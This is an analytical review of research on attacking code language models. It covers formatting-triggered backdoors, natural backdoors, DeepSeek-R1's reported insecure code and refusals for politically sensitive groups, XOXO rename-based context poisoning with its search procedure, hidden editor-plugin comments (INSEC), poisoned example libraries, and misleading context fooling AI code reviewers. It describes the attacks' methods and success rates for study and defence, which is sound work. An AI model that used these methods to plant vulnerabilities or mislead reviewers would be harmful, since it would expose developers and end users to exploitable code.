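The attack was weakest for SQL injection. In test files that a language model had written, the poisoned model produced this vulnerability 67.2% of the time with the trigger style, but also 25.3% of the time without it. In randomly chosen real files, the rate with the trigger style was 1.0%, probably because few of them called for a database query.

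The main tests compare Yapf-formatted code only with unformatted code, so they don't show what the model does with code from other formatters, which many developers use. The clean examples in the second stage were all unformatted, so the model may have partly learned to react to tidy code in general. In a smaller model, changing some of Yapf's settings at random lowered the success rate for poor input validation only from about 97% to about 91%, though further changes lowered it more. A backdoor that reacted to most tidy code would reach more victims but be much easier to find.

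The other four formatting styles were less selective triggers than Yapf. When Tran and colleagues used one of them, the poisoned model wrote command injection vulnerabilities for unformatted code 48% to 54% of the time, compared with 24% for Yapf in the same test.

Most of the defences they tried did little:

- Asking for secure code in the prompt had almost no effect.
- Further training on 8,000 secure files, tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, left the success rate for poor input validation at about 98% and lowered it from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection.
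- BEEAR, a defence that looks for a consistent shift in a model's internal representations, lowered the same two rates to 93.4% and 57.8%.
- SVEN, which steers a model towards secure code, cut the success rate to about 20%, but only 53% of the code would then compile, down from 99%.
- CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, caught 74% of the command injection and none of the poor input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting.

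Tran and colleagues counted a completion as insecure only if CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, flagged it, so a developer who ran CodeQL with the same checks would receive a warning about every successful attack in the table. CodeBreaker's disguised code was designed to avoid such warnings. An attacker might be able to combine the two methods, but nobody has shown this here.

The model's raw output also reveals the attack. Before writing any code, the poisoned model outputs a note on whether the input has the trigger style, and the attack relies on the editor to hide that note. Poisoning also reduced ordinary performance, from 85.4% of *HumanEval* problems solved by the original model to between 73.8% and 82.9% for the five poisoned versions. A developer who compared a poisoned version with the original might wonder why it was worse.

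Ye and colleagues rejected layout as a trigger because formatters would erase it. Their attacker can only put files into someone else's training data, and a developer might run a formatter over those files before training. Tran and colleagues' attacker trains the model and so controls the layout of every training example. When the developer later runs a formatter, it adds the trigger. This attacker doesn't have to act when the model is used, but needs far more control over how it is made.

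### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also pick up something like a trigger from clean data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) called such weaknesses natural backdoors and described them in models for images and ordinary language. In *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues looked for them in code models.

Researchers trained models on clean data, then used EliBadCode's search to look for names in the code that would act as triggers. In vulnerability detection, these natural triggers changed the answer for an average of 68.1% of programs with UniXcoder, 37.7% with CodeBERT and 6.4% with CodeT5. Planted triggers worked almost every time on the same models. In code summarisation and repair, the natural triggers usually worked less than 10% of the time.

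Some of these names reflect patterns in the training data. Chen and colleagues calculated how often each word in the code appeared alongside the target answer, then looked for words more than three standard deviations above the average. Every name they examined contained at least one such word. In code search, one name included `filename`, which often appears in code described with the word "file". Code with the whole name ranked 31.0% of the way down the results on average, compared with 40.9% when `filename` was removed. Removing words without a strong link to the target made much less difference.

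It is debatable whether this is a backdoor. In one example, a user searches for "Read credentials from file", and renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moves an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second in the results. That could mislead a programmer, but a search model is supposed to associate `filename` with files.

Other names look more like ordinary adversarial examples. One that fooled the vulnerability detector joined five words that programmers would hardly ever combine, one of which never appeared in the training collection. Chen and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on many inputs, because natural backdoors come from patterns in the data. But they found both kinds of name with an optimised search. An attacker still has to insert any name that a developer would never type.

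Defences that filter training data have no poison to remove in these cases. Retraining the models to ignore the names the search had found worked much better, reducing the average success rate in vulnerability detection to 3.0%. However, Chen and colleagues tested this defence on the same names used for retraining, so an attacker who found a different name could still succeed. The search also covers only names, so the study does not show whether layout or sentence-like comments can act as natural triggers.

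### DeepSeek and political terms

A better-known case involves DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the effect.

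CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, and collected five answers to each combination. With no description, 19% of the answers were insecure. When the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", 27.2% were. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%. It would score 1.08 on the scale that Tran and colleagues used for their backdoor, where 1 means no effect and 2 is perfect.

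The Tibet example is weaker than it looks. Each description had 250 answers, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 insecure answers. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But with 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, about six should pass the usual 5% test by chance.

The baseline also differs in two ways, because it mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's work, gives a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no political term. If the figures come from the same experiment, adding Tibet produced only 11 more insecure answers out of 250, which could easily be due to chance.

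The same article gives a rate of 42.1% when the control system was for the Islamic State, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the model refused 61% of requests for that group, and the tasks it accepted may not have been typical. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, but doesn't publish most of the rates or explain how it corrected for so many comparisons.

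Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could tell who the code was for (from a name in the program, for example). If it could, its own reaction to political terms might have influenced the results.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, describes several approaches that failed to reproduce the effect. In one test, the judge rated 85% of the answers insecure even without political terms, which left little room for an increase. The researcher also lacked a security background and many details of CrowdStrike's method. The attempt is therefore only weak evidence against the finding.

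If the effect is real, DeepSeek could have planted it, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely and offers no evidence of it. CrowdStrike instead suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly makes it behave badly elsewhere. Training to follow Chinese political rules might have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and it might then have written worse code for them. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, and Lawfare also describes the emergent misalignment explanation as speculation.

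The refusals are the best evidence that political training affects the model's coding. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the task in detail, while Western models almost always complied. This shows that the model treats the group differently, but a refusal is not hidden sabotage, and the two could have different causes.

Tom's Hardware mentions a more ordinary possible explanation, that the model had learned from less or poorer code related to places such as Tibet. One of CrowdStrike's results makes this less likely. A smaller model, which DeepSeek built by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, showed much the same effect, often more strongly. Llama had learned from different data, so the effect probably came from R1's answers, unless Llama already had a similar weakness.

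Models are also sensitive to wording more generally. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase from a request could change how often open models wrote insecure code. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) found that requirements such as convenience or simplicity cut the share of secure programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, from 49.3% to between 1.4% and 19.2%. Those requirements affected the task, while CrowdStrike's political terms did not. Still, the results show that a drop in security after a change of wording isn't by itself evidence of a political cause.

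CrowdStrike included non-political descriptions, such as a named retail company, which could help rule this out. But it reports the Western models' results only without the added terms, so readers can't tell whether the same terms would have made those models' code worse too.

Which copy of the model is used may also matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers to questions on topics sensitive in China, while a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Those questions were about politics and did not ask for code. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to give several models the same tasks, compare political terms with equally negative terms unrelated to China, and remove every mention of the client before judging the code.

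## Can edits elsewhere in a project change what an assistant writes?

An edit in one file can change what an assistant writes in another, because the model receives text from both. Researchers have shown this with comments, renamed variables and insecure example code. The evidence is strongest for insecure code, which current agents often copy. Renames that don't change what the code does have also worked, but mostly in simulated prompts and after thousands of attempts.

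### How an assistant gathers context

Suppose a developer types the first line of `read_report` and asks an assistant to finish the function. The model needs information about what `REPORTS` is and how the project usually reads files. The assistant therefore collects other pieces of code, joins them to the unfinished function and some fixed instructions, and sends everything to the model as one text.

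Some assistants choose these pieces by looking for code that resembles the unfinished part, some look up the definitions of imported names, and agents search the project themselves. The choice can affect whether the resulting code is secure. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write part of a program that reads GIF images and has to reject images with a width of zero. Four ways of gathering context didn't supply an example of this check, and the resulting code was exploitable in every run. A fifth found the check in code that reads another image format, and GPT-5.4 reproduced it every time.

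*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor. All seven automatically collected code from the file being edited, six from other files in the project, and two from other projects. None let developers view, limit or log what it collected. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

The combined text that the model receives usually doesn't show who wrote each part. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) divides it into *D*, which the developer wrote, and *U*, which came from elsewhere. Unless the assistant marks the boundary between them, a stranger's comment can influence the model's output as much as the developer's request.

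### Renaming something in shared code

XOXO, short for cross-origin context poisoning, exploits this mixing. The attacker renames a variable or function in shared code without changing how the program behaves. A colleague downloads the change and later asks an assistant for a new function. With the renamed code in its context, the model leaves out a safety check that it would otherwise have written. Unlike the black-box attacks described earlier, which altered the program under analysis, XOXO alters code that the model uses only as context.

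The attacker needs permission to change the shared project (commit rights). They must also know what the assistant will collect, anticipate what the colleague will ask for, and be able to query the same model. Štorek and colleagues argue that an insider could do this, because planned features are often listed in the project's issue tracker and companies tend to approve only a few assistants. The researchers also recovered several assistants' exact prompts by routing the network traffic through their own computer.

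Someone with commit rights could commit insecure code directly, but a reviewer or scanner might catch it, and the project's history would show who wrote it. With XOXO, the attacker's change contains no flaw, and the history would list the colleague as the author of the insecure function.

### Searching for a damaging rename

The attacker prepares the change by trying renames on their own copy of the project. The search uses the model's confidence in its answer, which Štorek and colleagues define as

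*α* = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to token *t*, given everything before it. The search first tries single renames, recording *α* for each. If none of them produces the desired flaw, it combines them, starting with those that lowered confidence the most.

In this invented example, the attacker wants a model to write `read_report` without its folder check. The third column converts *α* into a typical probability per token.

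| Renames in the shared code | Confidence, *α* | Probability per token | Folder check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 90% | Present |
| A | −0.16 | 85% | Present |
| B | −0.22 | 80% | Present |
| C | −0.09 | 91% | Present |
| D | −0.19 | 83% | Present |
| B and D | −0.31 | 73% | Present |
| B, D and A | −0.38 | 68% | Missing |

The attack assumes that two renames that each lower the model's confidence will usually lower it further when combined. Štorek and colleagues tested this assumption on open models and found strong statistical support for it. But a low-confidence answer isn't necessarily insecure, so the attacker still has to test each answer.

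### What the experiments found

Štorek and colleagues attacked eight models on three sets of Python problems. On *HumanEval+* and *MBPP+*, which contain short general exercises, the attack succeeded if a correct answer became incorrect. On *CWEval*, a set of security problems, the new answer had to pass every functional test but fail a security test. The rates below count only problems that the model originally answered correctly. They come from trying single renames without guidance, except those for GPT-4.1, which the researchers attacked only with the guided search.

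| Model | Bugs, *HumanEval+* | Bugs, *MBPP+* | Vulnerabilities, *CWEval* | Average queries, *CWEval* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT-4.1 (guided) | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Codestral 22B | 74.2% | 99.0% | 60.3% | 3,077 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 88.4% | 99.6% | 64.4% | 3,128 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76.9% | 95.3% | 66.7% | 3,143 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 99.9% | 48.9% | 4,059 |
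| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 70.8% | 81.3% | 48.3% | 3,962 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 43.5% | 73.2% | 23.1% | 5,927 |

Guiding the search raised the success rate by at most 8.8 percentage points on the two sets of general exercises. Claude's service doesn't provide token probabilities, so the guided search couldn't be used on Claude.

The paper gives three averages, which cover both versions of the search. Attacks succeeded 83.67% of the time at causing bugs and 52.26% at causing vulnerabilities. The headline figure of 73.20% is the average over the three problem sets. Two of the three measure bugs, so bugs count twice:

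(83.67 + 83.67 + 52.26) / 3 = 73.20.

The relevant figure for security is 52.26%, but it is based on very few problems. The published percentages are consistent with a *CWEval* set of only 25 problems, of which each model originally solved between 9 and 13 securely. The highest vulnerability rate, 66.67%, is equivalent to six problems out of nine, and Claude's 40% to four out of ten.

The vulnerabilities were mostly omissions. In one case, the researchers gave an unrelated name to a function that builds a welcome message. GPT-4.1 then left out a check for line breaks that it had previously included in a different function, which stores users' text in the header of a web response. Many of the bugs were also easy to miss. On almost half of the *HumanEval+* problems, at least one model wrote faulty code that passed more than 90% of the tests.

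The prompts were simulated, however. Each contained three randomly chosen functions from the same problem set, with an instruction to follow their style and naming and to reuse them if possible. Štorek and colleagues consider this a conservative test, since a real assistant would collect more code and more relevant code. But the instruction may have made the models depend more on the context.

An attacker who tries thousands of renames can find a damaging one even if almost all are harmless, so the results don't imply that ordinary renaming is dangerous. The results also depend on the attacker closely reproducing the colleague's prompt, because a rename found using one prompt may not work with another.

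*NameTrap* (2026) reports that XOXO succeeded only 2.1% of the time when limited to 200 queries. The paper's own attack, which uses misleading names that seem to justify insecure code, succeeded 23.4% to 56.0% of the time against six coding agents. An attacker may therefore gain more from choosing a name for its meaning than from a long search for an arbitrary one.

To measure the effect of edits without an attacker, Yu and colleagues gave neutral names to existing safeguards, such as functions that check permissions, throughout each project. The share of answers that were both working and secure fell by 3.1 percentage points, which suggests that models partly recognise safeguards by name.

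### The attack on GitHub Copilot

Štorek and colleagues also attacked a real assistant, GitHub Copilot, in a web application built with the Django framework. They shortened the name of a shared variable that referred to raw database queries, then asked Copilot to write a search feature. Copilot used Django's built-in protection when the variable had its original name, but wrote a query open to SQL injection when the name was shortened.

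This happened consistently over several sessions, and it still worked when the variable was in another file. Copilot's filter for insecure suggestions didn't stop this one. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and their later tests suggested that GitHub had fixed it. They don't say what GitHub changed, so the fix may not cover other renames. The variable's name also referred to the kind of query that caused the flaw, so this example is weak evidence about the effect of unrelated names.

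Štorek and colleagues measured only one defence, adversarial training, on three small models that detect defects in code. Their attack still succeeded 87.4% to 99.9% of the time. Those models judge the altered program itself, so the test doesn't show whether similar training would protect an assistant from altered context. They also considered removing descriptive names from the context, but expected this to make the assistant's code worse.

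### When the surrounding code is insecure

Context has a much larger effect when it contains an actual flaw. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as coding agents. They removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked the agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure.

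The share of secure answers was 25 to 49 percentage points lower with insecure code nearby than with secure code nearby, and 35.4 points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. There was no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the benefit from secure ones. In a separate test with 96 web applications, where the agents didn't need the neighbouring code, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of working, secure answers by 3.4 points, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4.

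Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. This supports the concern about XOXO's prompts, which gave a similar instruction. Warning the agents about bugs in existing code, or reminding them to write secure code, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

When asked to review their vulnerable code, three of the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time on average. They cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time when asked why they had written the code that way. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. A separate review step could therefore catch many of these flaws, though far from all.

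Sun and colleagues didn't study deliberate attacks, and their edits changed what the code did by adding or removing checks. An attacker who made the same edits would have to get insecure code past reviewers and scanners. The attacker could also look for flaws already in a project and wait for agents to copy them, without editing anything.

When Yu and colleagues added a single insecure example to contexts that already contained the right safeguard, the share of answers that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 percentage points.

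### Adding text to every request

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) describes INSEC, an attack that changes the assistant's context through the code editor instead of the project. A malicious editor plug-in inserts a short comment above the line that the assistant has to complete. The comment never appears on the developer's screen.

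In INSEC, the attacker finds the comment in advance by starting with several candidates, randomly replacing parts of them, and keeping those that most often lead to insecure code. The same comment works for many requests, unlike an XOXO rename. The attack raised the share of insecure completions on security-sensitive tasks from 22% to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, with almost no drop in how often the code worked. The search cost at most $5.80 for each type of weakness. The attack also worked against GitHub Copilot.

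The access required is a serious limitation, because a malicious plug-in can already run commands with the user's privileges. An attacker could use it to steal files or alter code directly, although insecure suggestions might be harder to trace. The optimised comments are also mostly unreadable, so they would look odd in a shared file. Jenko and colleagues suggest that assistants could check for text that recurs unusually often, clean prompts before sending them, and block the repeated queries needed to optimise the comments.

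Plain instructions in comments can also lead an assistant to write insecure code. Munir and colleagues tested such comments on ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks. The two sets of tasks differed, so the comments may not explain the whole gap. A reviewer could read such a comment and delete it, whereas a renamed variable contains no instruction to find.

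### Poisoning a library of examples

Retrieval-augmented code generation systems search a separate collection of code for examples that match the developer's request. An attacker who can publish code that later enters the collection needs no access to the developer's project or editor.

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, wrote 85 poisoned examples, each for one task they expected a developer to request. They took working code, introduced a chosen weakness and added a comment that falsely described the code as safe. They mixed these examples into a collection of 12,053 ordinary ones. The search returned the right poisoned example for all 85 requests, and three models with 9 to 16 billion parameters reproduced the weakness in 80% to 93% of cases. Adding security advice to the prompt as a defence lowered this to 40% to 71%.

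The retrieval result is less impressive than it seems, because each test request described the task that its poisoned example had been written for. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) shows how much knowing the requests in advance can help an attacker. One who knew them needed only seven vulnerable examples, about 0.075% of the collection, while one who didn't had to poison every entry to reach a similar rate of vulnerable code among the results.

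Both studies planted insecure code, so the collection's owner could scan code for vulnerabilities before adding it. That scan would not flag an XOXO rename.

### Tracking where context came from

An assistant could record the source of each piece of context and treat some sources with more caution. Munir and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Developers can train a model to prioritize trusted instructions, or mark outside text in the prompt and tell the model to treat it only as information. Both are meant to stop a model from obeying instructions from untrusted sources, so they are better suited to attacks that use malicious comments than to attacks that rename variables.

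A stricter method applies rules outside the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that labels every message and tool result with its origin. Because nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, the system passes the prompt's labels on to the model's response, then checks them before the agent uses a tool. A rule could, for example, stop an agent that has read an untrusted web page from running a command.

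*AgentKernel* (2026) notes that if a system applies these labels to a whole session, one untrusted web excerpt makes nearly everything in it unusable. Labelling each item separately is more practical, but it can miss an attacker's influence if the attacker obscures where a piece of text came from. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing methods slow agents down considerably.

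XOXO is an especially difficult case because the altered code comes from a colleague with permission to change the project. An assistant that distrusted all code by colleagues would have little code left to use. Labels could still help a reviewer decide which suggestions to check more carefully, such as security-critical code that drew on a recent change by a new contributor.

Investigators can also work backwards from a bad output. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) present methods for finding which texts in a long context led a model to produce it. Someone has to notice the bad output first, which is difficult when the flaw is a missing check. The investigator also needs a record of what the assistant sent to the model, and access to that model. Štorek and colleagues warn that such records would be expensive to keep, and that the company may have retired the model by the time anyone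 looks.

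## Why do attacks that leave the program's behaviour alone fall outside these threat models?

Researchers built the adversarial threat model for code around edits that leave a program's behaviour alone, such as renaming a variable, so not all such attacks fall outside it. The gap is in the text that comes with a program, because studies usually call a code model robust if it gives the same answer for every allowed rewrite of the program while the rest of its input stays fixed. An attacker can leave the program as it is and change a description, an earlier scan result or an author's name instead. In most experiments so far, such text affected whether language models accepted code, sometimes strongly, but one study of comments found no significant effect.

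### Three meanings of "no functional change"

People use the phrase "no functional change" for three different situations:

| What the attacker edits | Example | Does the adversarial threat model cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executed code, keeping its behaviour | Renaming `path` in `read_report` | Yes, by definition |
| Only non-executed text | Rewriting a comment, or the description of a proposed change | Comments in principle, though rarely in practice; descriptions no |
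| Nothing in the victim's input | The developer's own formatter supplies the trigger, as in *Poison with Style* | No, but the backdoor threat model may |

Comments are a borderline case. They are part of a program's text, but most of the attacks described earlier used lists of edits that excluded them. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe adversarial changes as minor modifications such as renaming variables or inserting dead code. Backdoor research has been broader. Chen and colleagues also mention words in comments as possible triggers, and Yang and colleagues list triggers in docstrings and prompt templates.

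XOXO doesn't fit neatly into the table because its attacker renames executed code, but in a different part of the project from the code the assistant is writing.

The manipulation is also separate from any vulnerability it helps to conceal. Suppose a contributor deletes the folder check from `read_report` and describes the change as a tidy-up. The description doesn't affect how the program runs, but the deletion does, and a test that requested a file outside the folder would catch it. With XOXO, the rename leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and the flaw appears later, in code that the assistant writes.

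### Robustness in one context says nothing about another

Chen and colleagues write a code model as a function from source code to an answer. As Shahriar and colleagues point out, a vulnerability detector in actual use also receives context, so its answer depends on both. Let *x* be the program and *c* its context, and let Δ(*x*) be the set of allowed rewrites of *x*. A model *f* is robust for *x* in the context *c*₀ if

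*f*(*x*′, *c*₀) = *f*(*x*, *c*₀) for every *x*′ in Δ(*x*).

This implies nothing about any other context. To prove it, take a detector *g* that gives the right answer for every program in some collection and for all their rewrites, and define

*f*(*x*, *c*₀) = *g*(*x*)
*f*(*x*, *c*₁) = "safe".

In the context *c*₀, this model makes no mistakes and no rewrite can fool it, but in *c*₁ it approves everything. It still counts as robust in *c*₁ by the definition above, since no rewrite changes its answer, so testing robustness separately in each context wouldn't expose the problem. A tester would have to give the model the same program in both contexts and compare the answers.

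This artificial example shows only what a robustness result can't guarantee, but a real model could behave a little like this without having a backdoor. If a model learned from ordinary training data that experienced engineers usually write sound code, it might apply a looser standard to any code with a famous name attached. As with natural backdoors, there would be no poisoned examples for a filter to find.

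Scanning the finished model for a trigger wouldn't help much either. EliBadCode searches for words to add to names in the program, while the influence here comes from the context. A developer who extended the search to the context might well find phrases that push the model towards "safe". But clean models may react to such phrases too, so finding one wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with this one. An attacker could also express the same idea in many other ways.

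Equivalence checks and tests are even less useful against this kind of manipulation. They compare the program before and after the manipulation, and since the program hasn't changed, the manipulation passes trivially.

### Willingness and discrimination

Reassuring text can make a detector miss more vulnerabilities either by making it less likely to flag code of any kind or by making it worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. A study can separate these effects only if it measures both hits (the share of vulnerable functions flagged) and false alarms (the share of safe functions flagged).

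Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements, offers a simple model. Suppose the detector gives each function a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The scores of safe functions form one bell curve and those of vulnerable functions another of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is

*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms),

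where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(90%) = 1.28. A change in willingness moves the threshold and leaves *d*′ alone. A loss of discrimination brings the curves closer together and lowers *d*′.

| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |
| Reassuring context, less willing to flag | 60% | 15% | 1.29 |
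| Reassuring context, worse at discriminating | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |

In the second row, the detector misses four times as many vulnerabilities as before, but it also raises far fewer false alarms, and *d*′ stays near 1.3. In the third row, it misses as many as in the second, but raises no fewer false alarms than before.

A developer could correct a change in the detector's willingness to flag code by moving the threshold back, but only if all code arrives with the same kind of context. Suppose an attacker attaches reassuring text to vulnerable code while honest contributors write neutral descriptions. The detector then flags 60% of the attacker's functions and 50% of the honest contributors' safe ones, as in the last row, and no single threshold can restore the original *d*′. If the attacker controls the context, a change in willingness does the same damage as a loss of discrimination.

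### Measurements with the code held fixed

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 safe counterparts. For each kind of surrounding text, they compared a reassuring version with an alarming one, for example by attributing the same function to a senior security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, four of the models flagged code with the alarming version.

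| Model | Author: hits / false alarms | Stated purpose of the review: hits / false alarms | Earlier verdict: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |

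The stated purpose of the review affected every model. In the version shown here, the request mentioned either the harm from missing a vulnerability or the delays that false alarms cause. Mentioning delays lowered hits by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request, while mentioning harm made almost no difference.

The other two cues sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. GPT-5.2 flagged less code when told that an earlier analysis had found it vulnerable. The author's identity changed Claude's verdict on 27 vulnerable functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other, so the hit rate hardly moved.

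Hits and false alarms rose and fell almost equally throughout the study. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes how willing models are to flag code but doesn't make them better at finding flaws. The claim that context doesn't improve detection is well supported, but their data can't establish whether it makes a capable detector worse. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and in every condition 49% to 55% of the functions a model flagged were vulnerable, which is close to the result of flagging at random. If a model already flags safe and vulnerable functions equally often, context can't make it worse at telling them apart, and its hits and false alarms can only change together.

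Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used an easier task on which models did better than chance. They asked six models to judge whether solutions to programming contest problems were correct, using 200 problems in each of five languages, with one right and one wrong solution per problem. They removed all comments and then added misleading ones. In the table, a hit is a wrong solution that the model rejected, and a false alarm is a right one that it rejected. The *d*′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

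| Model and language | Added comment | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, C++ | None | 77.5% | 45.0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, C++ | States that the code is correct | 54.0% | 18.6% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, Java | None | 63.3% | 13.5% | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o, Java | Wrongly describes what the code does | 78.5% | 40.2% | 1.04 |

The comment that called the code correct made Llama much less likely to reject code, whether correct or incorrect, but no worse at telling the two apart. The wrong description made GPT-4o more likely to reject both and also lowered its *d*′, with the same result in C++, Python and JavaScript, probably because the model partly judged the code against the false description instead of the actual problem. So context can affect both how likely a model is to reject code and how well it tells correct code from incorrect code, depending on the context's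 content.

These are old models, but *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that judge code, also reports that all 26 it tested were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

### Claims that a model could check

An author's job title gives no specific information about the code, but Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied statements that a model could check by reading the function. They wrote a static analyser that lists risky operations, such as reading from an array, and notes which checks protect each one. They ran it on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one patched, and then falsified some of the notes. They gave vulnerable functions a false assurance that the missing check was present, and patched functions a false alarm that the newly added check was missing. They compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations.

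False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. False alarms had the opposite of the intended effect, raising its accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led the model to look for the check and find it. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any.

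A change in the models' willingness to flag code doesn't easily explain this on its own, because false alarms should then have made them flag more of the patched functions. The models' written answers suggest that they were more likely to check alarms than assurances. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually identify a false assurance but often didn't check unless asked.

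The size of the effect is uncertain. On a new set of functions, deepseek-chat's detection fell by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. When Liu and Gao pooled three sets, the fall was 8 points and significant. One Qwen model's answers contradicted false assurances more often than false alarms. Assurances seemed not to affect its detection at first, but it fell by 11 points on the new set.

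### Why one study found almost nothing

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and added comments designed to make a reviewer overlook the flaw. Detection barely changed in any of the eight models tested. It fell from 95.0% to 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93.0% to 91.9% for GPT-5.2, and stayed at 91.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the differences was statistically significant, even for three weaker open models that detected between 53% and 72% of the flaws without the added comments.

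Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Shahriar and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rewording the request moved those models' hit rates by about 20 points. Several other differences probably matter more.

Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, each with a single flaw that static analysers could also detect. Shahriar and colleagues used real functions that the models could hardly tell apart. Context should influence a model more when the code leaves it unsure, and their results support this. The author's identity changed hit rates by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require careful reasoning, such as using memory after the program has released it, and by 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

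The position of the text may matter too. Thornton put the misleading statements in comments inside the material under review, while Shahriar and colleagues put theirs in the request, where they looked like information from the user. Developers increasingly train models to give the user's words more weight than the contents of a file, and Thornton suggests this training as one reason for the robustness.

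Thornton also measured only the net change in detection. For Llama 3.3, the comments coincided with 12 new misses and 11 new detections, which almost cancel out. Some of those 23 changes may be random variation, since each test ran only once, but the comments may still have affected individual programs despite a net change of one point. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, so the results can't separate a model's willingness to report flaws from its ability to tell flawed code from sound code. Thornton also counted a flaw as detected if the model's response contained a suitable keyword, which could appear without any real analysis. In a small audit, one of 14 responses to the more elaborate comments did little more than repeat the comment.

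Finally, Thornton wrote the comments in advance and didn't adapt them to any model. Like random renaming, this kind of test measures typical robustness and provides little evidence about the worst case. One comment caused three models to miss the same flaw. The study is good evidence that an ordinary misleading comment won't usually hide an obvious flaw from a strong model. It is much weaker evidence about subtle flaws, determined attackers or text outside the code.

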